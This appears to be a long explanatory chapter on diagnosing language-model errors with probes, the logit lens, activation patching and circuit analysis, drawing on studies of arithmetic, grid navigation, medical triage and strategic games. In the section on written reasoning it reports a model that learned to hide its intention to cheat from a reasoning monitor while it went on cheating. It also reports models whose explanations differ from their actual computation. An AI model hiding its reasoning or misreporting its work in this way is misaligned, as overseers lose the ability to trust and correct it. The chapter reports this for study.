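Human-like errors support a claim about representation when difficulty and remembered answers can't easily account for them. Suppose a model gets twenty newly generated three-digit subtraction problems wrong, and each answer is what a pupil would get by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in every column. Difficulty might explain why the model errs, but not why it gives those particular answers. There are about 400,000 such problems, so the model is unlikely to have seen these wrong answers before. If it also correctly solves problems that need no borrowing, such as 586 − 243, as the pupil would, there is good reason to think it follows the pupil's rule or a very similar one. A kappa calculated from the same answers would support a much weaker conclusion.

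Such a match also lets researchers use what teachers know about the bug, including which problems to ask next. But a model can share one human misunderstanding and have others that no person has, so it may still produce potemkins.

Evidence from inside a model can strengthen the case further. Studdiford and Lupyan looked for neurons, the network's individual computing units, that responded to the particular content of a problem, such as whether Ali was standing near a city or a painting, and for neurons that responded to its abstract structure. When they disturbed the neurons' activity, they found that the content-sensitive ones were disproportionately responsible for the models' resemblance to human answers. They suggest that people's everyday reasoning also relies heavily on matching patterns, but they couldn't run the same experiment on people, so that claim still rests on the similarity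 of the errors.

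## Finding out what information the model holds when it errs

Unicode, the standard that gives each emoji its code, doesn't include a seahorse. In 2025, several language models kept trying to produce one anyway. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025) traces the discovery of this behavior to a 6 September post on X about GPT-5. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, ChatGPT produced other emojis with comments such as "Wait, no, yes, here you go, no, not at all", while Google's Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly.

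The obvious explanation is a false belief. In Opper's *is there a seahorse emoji*, a poll of models, GPT-5 answered that major platforms support a dedicated seahorse emoji. Many people think they remember one too. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes Theia Vogel, who suggests that models may have learned the belief from such people, or may have generalised from the many other sea creatures in Unicode. (Get Info's *Long time no sea* reports that a seahorse emoji did once exist outside Unicode, though not in the early sets where people had looked for it.)

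A false belief that a seahorse emoji exists explains why a model says there is one, but not why it then outputs a fish emoji, or why it rejects the fish and tries again. *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (Vogel, 2025) explains this loop using the logit lens, which reads a model's predictions from its intermediate layers.

### The logit lens

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to that vector. These numbers are the model's activations, and unlike the weights, they change with every input. After the last layer, the model compares the last token's vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the higher the probability it gives that token of coming next.

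The logit lens applies this last step to the vector from an earlier layer. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) writes it as

p(l) = softmax(E · LayerNorm(h(l)))

where h(l) is the vector at layer l, LayerNorm rescales it, E is the table of stored token vectors, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, and found that the predictions approach the final one gradually from layer to layer, often coming close to it long before the end.

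A toy model with two-number vectors shows what goes wrong with the seahorse emoji. The first number stands for "seahorse" and the second for "emoji". When the model is about to produce a seahorse emoji, it builds the vector (1, 1). It scores each token by multiplying the matching numbers in this vector and the token's vector, then adding the results.

| Token | Stored vector | Score | Probability |
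|---|---|---|---|
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 26% |
| Tropical fish emoji | (0.6, 1) | 1.6 | 48% |
| Pizza emoji | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 26% |

A seahorse emoji with the stored vector (1, 1) would have had the highest score, 2.0. No such emoji exists, so the model outputs the fish. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang giving essentially this explanation. The model combines "seahorse" with "emoji", as it would have to if the token existed, and the last step picks the nearest existing token. The model then reads the fish as part of its input, so it can detect the mismatch, apologise, and build the same vector again.

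The model's internal state correctly represented a seahorse but was wrong about what the model could output. Someone who saw only the fish it produced might wrongly conclude that it confuses seahorses with fish. According to the blogger Spicker, a model can hold a good deal of information about the world but lack information about which tokens it can produce.

The lens can mislead because it ranks tokens even when the vector has nothing to do with words. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a LessWrong post, warns that a lens can score well just by predicting common tokens such as commas. One variant tested there seemed to win at 7 of 11 layers, but its top predictions across all the prompts came from only nine tokens, all filler. An observer should therefore check that the readings change when the question does.

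### Three causes of the same wrong answer

The model that counted four days from 27 February to 2 March 1900 might have erred for any of three reasons. Information about whether 1900 was a leap year might be missing from its activations. The information might be present but distorted, so that the activations represent 1900 as a leap year. Or the activations might contain the correct information, but the model doesn't use it when it answers "four". Only the second case is a misrepresentation. In the third, anyone who inferred the model's information from its answer would wrongly conclude that it represented 1900 as a leap year.

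Behaviour alone can sometimes reveal information that a model holds but doesn't use. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on made-up terms and names. When asked what a term meant, the models invented an answer 33.4% of the time, but when asked whether it existed, they wrongly treated it as real only 16.2% of the time. If both questions covered the same terms, then at least half of the invented meanings were for terms whose existence the model denied when asked directly. A denial doesn't always reflect knowledge, though. In the same study, the models that most often declined to answer about made-up concepts also tended to decline more often about real ones.

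*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* looked for a similar distinction inside three older models, Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J. It used the logit lens to measure how highly the true answer ranked at each layer when a model got a fact wrong, and identified two mechanisms behind these errors. One involves the components that add information about the answer to the vector, and the other the attention components that extract it. These correspond roughly to missing and unused information.

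### How to train and test a probe

An observer can use a probe to look for any information they can label, including information the logit lens can't show because it doesn't resemble a prediction of the next token. For the calendar error, the observer would write questions about several hundred years and label each year as a leap year or an ordinary one. They would then run the model on every question and record its vector at one layer and one token, often the last token of the question. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model with 28 layers, this vector has 3,584 numbers.

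The observer then fits a small classifier to the vectors, most often a logistic regression:

P(leap year | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constant b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, while the model stays unchanged. For example, if h had only two numbers, (2, −0.5), with w = (1.5, 1) and b = −1, the sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probe would give an 82% probability of a leap year.

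The test has to use years that were not in the probe's training set, not just new wordings about the same years, since the probe could have memorised which of those are leap years. Between 1801 and 2099, divisibility by four gives the correct label for every year except 1900. A probe trained on the other years in that range could learn to detect divisibility by four, and it would then classify 1900 as a leap year even if the model represented it correctly. The observer would wrongly conclude that the model's information was distorted. To avoid this, the training set should include other century years, such as 1700 and 2100.

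It also helps to know how well a classifier would do without the model, either by always guessing the most common label or by using only the raw question. The observer then applies the probe to the questions the model got wrong. If the probe gives the correct label there, the information is present, though the model may not use it. If the probe fails everywhere, the information may be missing, or present in a form that this kind of probe can't detect.

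### Wrong moves on a distorted map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for distorted information in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a grid to a goal, one step at a time. It received the whole grid as text, with one symbol for each cell, so it had all the information it needed. The grids were 7 to 15 cells wide and ranged from open spaces to mazes without loops. Every move in the open grids lay on a shortest route to the goal, but a third of the moves in the mazes did not.

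To find out how the model represented a grid, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. They trained a probe that takes these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and classifies the cell as agent, goal, wall, open space or padding (which fills out small grids to full size). Running the probe on every cell produces a decoded map. The main probe, a small neural network, classified about 70% of the cells correctly, and 75.7% at best.

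The probe's maps were imprecise. It found 83% to 99% of the goals, but it also labelled neighbouring cells as goals and often missed walls. The most probable cell for the goal or the agent was, on average, less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids. The probe's accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned about its move to 60% afterwards. Arghal and colleagues suggest that by then the activations mainly encode the next action.

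A linear probe scored only 39.1%, and the paper infers from this that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. But the probe's design alone could explain the low score. A linear probe that receives the activations and coordinates side by side can only divide a grid into patches with straight edges, one for each kind of cell, so it couldn't reproduce scattered walls however clearly the model represented them.

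The researchers then checked whether the moves that were wrong on the true grid would have been optimal on the decoded map. Suppose the goal is directly to the right of the agent and the model moves up. If the decoded map puts the goal one row higher, moving up begins one of the shortest routes, so the map would account for the error. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. The share was 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in mazes.

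These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often a wrong map would justify a move by chance. Arghal and colleagues don't report a baseline of this kind, but a rough one is easy to calculate. Suppose each decoded map were swapped for the map of an unrelated grid. In an open area m cells wide, moving up is optimal whenever the goal is in a higher row than the agent, which has a probability of

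m / (2(m + 1))

In grids with only outer walls, 5 × 5 cells are free in the smallest and 13 × 13 in the largest, so a random move has a 42% to 46% chance of being optimal. In a maze without loops, only one of the four moves is ever optimal, so the chance is 25%. The decoded maps beat both baselines, by a wide margin in the grids with few walls and by about 12 percentage points in the mazes, where the model made most errors.

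A shuffled map is also too weak a baseline, because the decoded map is roughly right. A fairer one would be the true grid with random errors about as large as the probe's. If the goal is several cells directly to the right and the model moves up, shifting the goal at random to one of its eight neighbouring cells makes that move optimal three times out of eight. An imprecise probe could therefore account for many wrong moves even if the model represented the grid perfectly.

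If the model chose its moves from the decoded map, they should fit that map better than they fit the true grid. On average they fit it slightly worse: 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% on the true grid. On the largest grids, the published percentages imply that about 13% of moves were optimal only on the decoded map and about 13% only on the true grid. On the smallest grids, about 1% were optimal only on the decoded map and about 9% only on the true grid.

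Arghal and colleagues attribute the shortfall to reducing a blurry map to one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions for each, the moves fit the decoded maps better than they fit the true grid. But with more candidates, a move is more likely to be optimal for at least one of them, so some of this improvement would occur with any map.

They also made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves, then copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying a single layer's activations never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the points in the text where the probe had decoded the map. Copying all the layers at once always changed it, but this is not very informative, because replacing every layer's activations for the grid amounts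 to giving the model the other grid.

Some wrong moves may be unrelated to the map. In a separate test, the researchers put a useless key in the grid, and 75% of the model's non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Distorted information remains a plausible cause of many of the navigation errors, but the evidence that the model acts on the decoded map is weak.

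### Medical hazards that a model missed

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report what looks like a clear case of a model not using information it holds. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages and case descriptions and asked it to identify any hazard and recommend an action. Doctors had judged that 144 of the cases involved a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous combination of drugs. The model's written answers flagged 65 of these (45.1%). Yet a linear probe on its activations scored a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time (an AUROC of 0.982).

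If the model held the information, changing its activations might make it use that information. Basu and colleagues tried four methods. The first used a different model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts whose values a user can overwrite. For each case, they reset the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of hazard.

The second method used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a large set of features, of which only a few should be active at once. The researchers found 3,695 features associated with hazards and fixed the top 20 at their average values in cases that Qwen flagged correctly. The third and fourth methods added a vector to Qwen's activations. This vector pointed from the average activation for missed hazards towards the average for detected ones. One method added it at layer 22, which the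 researchers chose with the logit lens, and the other at layer 23, where the probe worked best.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Resetting random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Fixing hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Fixing random features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
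| Adding a vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Adding a vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |
| Adding a random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 (4%) | 9 of 65 (14%) |

Resetting hazard concepts worked no better than resetting random ones. The best targeted setting was zero, so the model caught some extra hazards after the researchers switched its hazard concepts off. This looks like the effect of general disruption. Fixing features changed no outcomes, whether the features were relevant or random, so the method may have been too weak to test anything.

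The added vectors did better. At strength 1 they corrected as many cases as they lost, as a random vector did, but at higher strengths they corrected many more than they lost. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random vector at strength 10. They also calculated the vector from the same cases they tested it on, which may have inflated the result. Even the best method left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected.

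The logit lens did not detect what the probe found. Basu and colleagues tracked words such as "emergency" and "ambulance" and found that these words had an average rank of 13,380 out of 152,064 tokens at the last layer, even when the model went on to flag the hazard. This isn't surprising, because the lens shows candidates for the next token, and few answers begin with such words.

### How much of the hazard information was unused

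Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. They get it by subtracting the model's sensitivity, 45.1%, from an AUROC of 98.2%, but these measure different things. Sensitivity is the share of hazards the model flags. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hazard gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. Suppose a classifier scores two hazards at 0.4 and 0.3 and two harmless cases at 0.2 and 0.1. Its AUROC is 100%, but if it raises an alarm only above 0.5, its sensitivity is zero.

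Accuracy is a fairer basis for comparing the probe with the model. The probe classified 96% of the 400 cases correctly, making 15 errors. The model classified 70% correctly, flagging 65 hazards and passing 216 harmless cases. Even if all 15 of the probe's errors were missed hazards, its sensitivity would be 90%, still twice the model's.

Much of this gap comes from how the researchers scored the answers. Their software counted a hazard as detected only if the answer contained a phrase from a list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". The model often advised the care coordinator to contact the patient's healthcare provider instead, which didn't count. With a better list, sensitivity rose from 45.1% to 72.9%, still at least 17 points below the probe's. The original list also seems a poor test for 21 of the hazards that concerned privacy, where the right response may not be to call a doctor.

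So the model had already caught about 40 of the 79 hazards that the researchers tried to correct. They argue that the scoring affected steered and unsteered answers equally and so didn't bias the comparison. But they built the steering vector from the difference between "missed" and "detected" cases. If half the misses differed from the detections mainly in wording, the vector may partly have pushed the model to write "call your doctor", and some of the corrections may only be changes in wording.

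The other weakness is that a probe could score well on this data by detecting only who wrote each case. Half the cases were descriptions written by a doctor for the study, and 132 of those 200 were hazards. The other half were real patient messages, and only 12 of those 200 were hazards. A probe that labeled every case from the doctor a hazard, and every patient message harmless, would catch 132 of the 144 hazards and correctly pass 188 of the 256 harmless cases. Its AUROC would be 83%, and its accuracy would be 80%, higher than the model's own 70%.

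But the source can't explain the whole result. There are 144 × 256, or 36,864, ways to pair a hazard with a harmless case, and an AUROC of 98.2% means the probe ranked about 660 of these pairs in the wrong order. In 8,976 of the pairs, the doctor wrote both cases. Even if every mistake fell among those, the probe ranked 93% of them correctly without help from the source. The same reasoning gives much less assurance about the real messages, which make up only 2,256 pairs, because the probe might have ranked as few as 71% of those correctly.

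The probe may have picked up little more than vocabulary. It already had an AUROC of 96.4% on the first layer's activations averaged over all the tokens in a case, and that average mostly reflects which words occur. A list of alarming words might do nearly as well, but matching words is not the same as recognising a hazard. Later layers added less than two percentage points. To find out how much the model itself contributes, researchers could train a classifier on word counts for comparison, or train the probe on the doctor's cases and test it on the real messages.

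The triage study shows that Qwen's activations contain enough information to identify most of the hazards it missed, but not that the model had worked out that these patients were in danger. For some purposes the difference doesn't matter. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as a separate monitor that flags cases for a person to review. This would work even if the probe responded only to vocabulary, as long as it still detected hazards in real messages.

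### Beliefs and moves in strategic games

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) included the comparison with raw inputs that the triage study lacked. In it, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B played games in which they had to infer something hidden. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round. The model sees the payoffs and all past moves but has to infer how likely the opponent is to choose each letter. The other games were a version of poker and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and the others try to identify that player.

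Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes on the models' activations just before each move, and also asked the models directly for the hidden information. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of the five tasks. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers used the models' own stored word vectors, much as the logit lens does, instead of training a probe.

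They then trained the same kind of classifier on the information in the prompt. It predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, since a count of past moves gives a good estimate. It stayed near chance on two harder tasks, inferring which of two types of player the opponent was and finding the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. The probes did better on both, so the models must have computed something that wasn't easy to read from the prompt.

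To measure how well the models used their information, the researchers calculated what each would have earned by choosing the best reply to the opponent strategy that the probe decoded. Suppose playing A earns the model 6 if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while playing B earns 3 and 5. If the probe indicates a 70% chance that the opponent will play A, then A earns an average of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 and B earns 3.6, so A is the best reply. A rough estimate is often good enough because A remains the best reply for any estimate above 50%.

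The models would have earned more by replying this way than they actually did in about 95% of games. Llama would have gained 96.2% of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's exact strategy.

This is good evidence that the models played badly, but weaker evidence that they failed to use a belief about the opponent. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of the games one action should pay the model more whatever the opponent does. In their sample prompt, for example, B pays the model 9.6 or 7.9 and A pays 4.2 or 4.4, yet the model chose A in two of the three past rounds shown. A player can choose correctly in that game by comparing the payoffs, without predicting the opponent's move. Separating these games from the rest would show how much of the lost payoff depended on information about the opponent.

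Other results also suggest that the models have trouble turning information into a choice. When the researchers pushed a model's activations towards a different belief about the opponent's strategy, its play moved in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they wrote the decoded belief into the prompt, the models' choices changed substantially but their payoffs didn't consistently improve. If the only problem had been that the information wasn't reaching the decision, stating it in the prompt should have helped.

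Part of the problem was Llama's preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best reply, but gave B much less when B was the best reply. The preference stayed with the letter when the researchers reordered the options. In this setting, an observer who inferred a belief about the opponent from a wrong "A" would often be mistaken.

The other two causes of error also appeared in the games. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another type 40%. By Bayes' theorem, each time the opponent plays A, the odds that it is the first type should double. Early in a game, Llama's decoded beliefs shifted by about the right amount, but later they shifted too little, which is a form of distortion. When the model had to work out each type's strategy from its payoffs before it could tell the types apart, probes sometimes did little better than chance.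 In those cases, information about the opponent's type was missing, or at least not available to a linear probe.

Sobotka and colleagues had no access to the activations of newer models, so they tested them through their verbal answers. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between stated beliefs and play mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

The larger open models chose the best reply most often in the condition where the opponent's type was hardest to decode. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that in that condition the models may have responded directly to the past moves and payoffs, without representing the opponent's type.

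## Tracing which computation produced the error

A language model can be asked how it reached an answer, but its description may not match what it did. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared the two in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The model correctly gave the sum of 36 and 59 as 95. When asked how, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, and add the tens.

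Lindsey and colleagues traced a computation with two parts that run in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other looks up only the last digit. If one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, the sum ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The computation never carries a one. Anthropic suggests that the model's explanation differs from its computation because, in training, it learned to explain addition from explanations people had written but had to develop its own way of adding.

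Suppose the model had answered 85 instead. A teacher would suspect a forgotten carry, and the model's explanation would seem to confirm it. But an estimate that was ten too low would also give 85, because the last digit would still be correct. The observer could tell the two causes apart by asking for 32 + 54. That sum has no carry to forget, but a poor estimate could still turn 86 into 76 or 96.

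### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their working before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this working can influence the answer, because the model reads it back as input. An observer can test whether it did by editing the working. Suppose a model writes that 1900 was a leap year and then answers that 2 March came four days after 27 February. The observer changes the line to say that 1900 was an ordinary year and has the model answer again. If it now answers "three", the line contributed to the error. If it still answers "four", the error probably came from somewhere else.

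Anthropic describes the worry as a model "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion". Training can make written reasoning even less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating, so anyone monitoring its reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. The researchers recommend that developers avoid putting strong pressure on models' written reasoning.

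Written reasoning is therefore better evidence that a model guessed than that it didn't. If a model writes that it is going to guess from the answer options, there is seldom much reason to doubt it. But a model may also guess without saying so, especially if its developers rewarded reasoning that looked good. An outside observer usually can't find out whether they did.

### Changing the activations

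Observers can edit a model's activations as well as its working. A probe shows that the activations contain some information. To find out whether the answer depends on that information, the observer has to change it and see whether the answer changes.

The most common intervention is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model wrongly answers "four" to the calendar question about 1900 but correctly answers "three" to the same question about 1901. The observer runs the model on the 1901 question and stores its activations. They then run it on the 1900 question, replace the vector at one token and one layer with the corresponding stored vector, and let the model continue.

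To measure the result, the observer takes the model's score for "four" minus its score for "three". (These scores, called logits, are the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities.) A difference d of 2 means that the model prefers "four" by e² to 1, or about seven to one. The effect of a patch is

effect = (d₁₉₀₀ − d_patched) / (d₁₉₀₀ − d₁₉₀₁)

An effect of 0% means that the patch changed nothing, and 100% means that the model now answers exactly as it does for 1901. Here are some invented results:

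| Activations copied from the 1901 run | Difference d | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0% |
| The year, layer 5 | −2.5 | 90% |
| The year, layer 20 | 1.8 | 4% |
| The last token, layer 20 | −2.0 | 80% |
| All | −3.0 | 100% |

These results would suggest that the information behind the error is at the year in layer 5 and has moved to the last token by layer 20. They wouldn't show what the information is, because 1901 differs from 1900 in several ways, such as being odd, and the patch copies all of them. As a check, the observer could copy activations from the 1800 question, on which the model makes the same mistake. That patch should leave the answer at "four". If it doesn't, patching is disturbing something else.

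Ablation removes the information a component carries by replacing its output with zero, its average output over many inputs, or its output on another input. If the error disappears, the component probably contributed to it. The component may have contributed even if the error remains, because other components can compensate for the loss.

Othello-GPT was an early demonstration of how interventions can test whether a network uses the information a probe decodes. In 2022, Kenneth Li and others trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Its input never included the board, but probes could decode the position of the pieces from its activations. The researchers then edited the activations until the probe decoded a board with one piece changed, and the network's predicted moves changed to match. Compared with the legal moves on the edited board,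 the predictions contained about 2.7 mistakes on average without the edit and 0.1 with it. This is much stronger evidence of use than the grid maps or the triage study provided.

### Neurons involved in the 9.11 error

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tended to answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. In *Monitor* (2024), researchers at Transluce searched for neurons that were influencing this wrong answer. They used short descriptions of every neuron in Llama, written by a language model that Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had trained for a companion study, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. Some of the neurons they found had descriptions about the September 11 attacks, and others about Bible verses. When the researchers ablated (suppressed) these neurons, Llama answered correctly.

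Both topics suggest a reason for the error, since verse 11 of a chapter comes after verse 8, and 11 September comes after 8 September. Reading decimals as verses or dates, like reading them as software versions, puts them in the same order as the whole-number rule. The neurons are another kind of evidence, and they suggest explanations that no catalogue of children's misunderstandings would include.

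A single corrected answer is weak support, though, because the question has only two possible answers, and an intervention that made the model answer at random would correct it about half the time. An observer should also suppress the same number of unrelated neurons and try many pairs of decimals. If the verse reading causes the error, suppressing the verse neurons should help with pairs like 6.35 and 6.8 and make little difference to pairs like 6.3 and 6.8, where verse order gives the correct answer. Changing the context to metres is an independent test, as with the software-version reading.

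### Circuits that leave out the errors

A longer explanation links many components into a circuit, a subset of the model that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. The best-known circuit completes sentences such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with the correct name, "Sara". Kevin Wang and others worked it out by hand in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. The circuit consists of 26 attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others use this to suppress the repeated name, and "name movers" then copy the remaining name to the output.

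Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. The usual measure, faithfulness, compares m, the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong names, in the circuit C, the full model M and an empty circuit ∅:

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m_M − m_∅)

The 26 heads score 0.956, where 1 means that, on average, the circuit prefers the right name as strongly as the full model does. But GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name in only 884 of 100,000 test sentences, so a circuit that always chose correctly would match the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its errors.

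Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, therefore measured agreement separately on the sentences the model gets right and the ones it gets wrong:

A_ok = P(circuit's answer = model's answer | model is right)

A_err = P(circuit's answer = model's answer | model is wrong)

The second quantity is error agreement, which credits a circuit only when it produces the same wrong answer as the model. A different wrong answer counts against the circuit, as does the right answer. Besides the handmade circuit, Zhang and colleagues tested circuits from three automated methods, which are designed to match the model's output probabilities and don't specially reward correct answers.

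| Circuit | Size | Correct choices matched | Errors matched | Correct choices matched, similar margins | Errors matched, similar margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handmade | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% | 11.1% |

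These results come from replacing the outputs of ablated components with averages. There are only two names to choose from, so tossing a coin would reproduce half of the errors. All four circuits reproduce fewer than half. They usually choose the right name where GPT-2 chooses the wrong one, so they explain how the model could do the task better than it does.

The last two columns show a control for how close each decision was. Models tend to make errors when two answers have nearly equal scores, and almost any disturbance can reverse a close decision. Zhang and colleagues were able to pair 805 of the 884 errors with correct answers that had won by a similarly narrow margin, within 0.1 logits. The circuits matched fewer of these correct answers than of correct answers in general, but still far more than of the errors.

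The objection is stronger on other tasks. On hard multiple-choice science questions, one circuit for Llama-3.1 8B matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors, but only 46.7% of the correct answers that were closely decided. Narrow margins can therefore account for the entire gap between correct answers and errors. On a code documentation task, one circuit matched more of the model's errors (69.4%) than of its correct answers (65.6%). So circuits often miss errors, but not always, and sometimes only because the errors were closely decided.

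The rarity of errors might also explain why automated methods ignore them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving errors half the total weight while ACDC searched for a circuit. Average agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues had more success adding parts to the handmade circuit. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each restoring one attention head at one position in the sentence. Their search rewarded additions that reproduced errors, and penalised large additions and those that reduced agreement on correct answers. It ended with 63 additions.

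They then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model had got wrong. The original circuit reproduced 32 of these errors (14.2%) and the larger one 169 (75.1%). Agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%, a loss of 106 sentences. On another 5,200 sentences, it fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5-point limit they had set for the search.

Two controls make the improvement more convincing. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, so adding any parts helps a little. The second control shifted the original circuit's logits by a fixed amount in favour of the repeated name. Every error in this task consists of choosing that name, so a general bias towards it will reproduce some of them. When the bias was set to lose the same number of correct answers, it reproduced only 20.4% of the errors.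 The larger circuit must therefore capture something about which sentences the model gets wrong.

The error seems to depend partly on the object in the sentence, such as the bone. In 137 sentences, the original circuit chose the right name and the larger one reproduced the model's error. The researchers made a second version of each sentence with "snack" as the object. They then ran the larger circuit on the original sentence, but replaced what the restored heads had picked up from the object with what they would have picked up from "snack". This corrected the answer in 107 of the 137 cases. When they also held the name-suppressing heads at their original values, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object apparently affects how strongly these heads suppress the repeated name.

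Five heads in the first layer also contribute to the errors by changing how the model represents the correct name before later heads retrieve it. Copying this change into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, and copying the change in the name-suppressing signal reproduced 120. These counts add up to more than 137, so in some sentences either change alone can produce the wrong answer.

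Whether Courtney gave away a bone or a snack doesn't affect who received it, and someone testing the model's grasp of names would probably never think to vary the object. The circuit analysis suggests a new group of questions that the model might treat as similar. An observer can check this without looking inside the model again, by changing the object in the sentences and seeing whether the errors disappear.

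Zhang and colleagues call error agreement a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. In the small model Qwen-2.5 0.5B, they raised it from 38.5% to 62.8% on science questions just by adjusting the circuit's final scores for each answer letter, which doesn't explain how the model reached its answers. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can give the same output as the model on one input while computing a very different function. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from the same automated method and found that faithfulness, a standard score, can rank a worse circuit above a better one.

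### Failures on ordinary benchmarks

The sentences about names all follow a few templates, so it is easy to construct pairs for patching, but most failures that people care about have no matching prompt. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks of instruction following, mathematics, programming and long tasks with software tools.

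One method looks for the first wrong token in an answer and a better token that the model could have produced there. It then divides the difference between the two tokens' logits into positive and negative contributions from each word of the input. In one case, the user asked for an itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. The word "commas" in the instructions should have counted heavily against that choice, but the method found that it did so only in the larger Qwen3-4B.

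Few failures allowed a clean comparison of this kind. Tan and colleagues required that the better token put the answer back on course and that the model clearly prefer the wrong one. Only 17.0% of failures on the tool-using tasks met these conditions, 19.6% in programming, 20.8% in instruction following and 40.7% in mathematics. Failures were usually excluded because no replacement token met the standard. This ruled out about two-thirds of the failures in instruction following and tool use, so many errors evidently aren't caused by a single wrong token.

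Tan and colleagues analysed 57 of the clean cases in more detail, from every benchmark except the tool-using one. They found an apparent cause in 34 (60%) by examining the contributions of the input words. For the other 23, they traced how the contributions developed from layer to layer, which explained some cases but left many of the mathematical errors unexplained. In one of these, the model had to continue "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4" and chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. Knowing which words influenced that choice reveals little about how the model calculated the power.

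In a first round of annotation, the researchers could assign a cause in 18 of 21 instruction-following cases, 12 of 19 programming cases and 5 of 16 mathematical ones. Multiplying these rates by the shares of clean cases suggests that the method explained roughly 12% to 18% of all failures on these benchmarks. This estimate depends on judgement, since two annotators working separately in this round agreed on whether attribution explained a case only 71% of the time in instruction following, 50% in mathematics and 47% in programming. Agreement on programming rose to 88% after they discussed their definitions.

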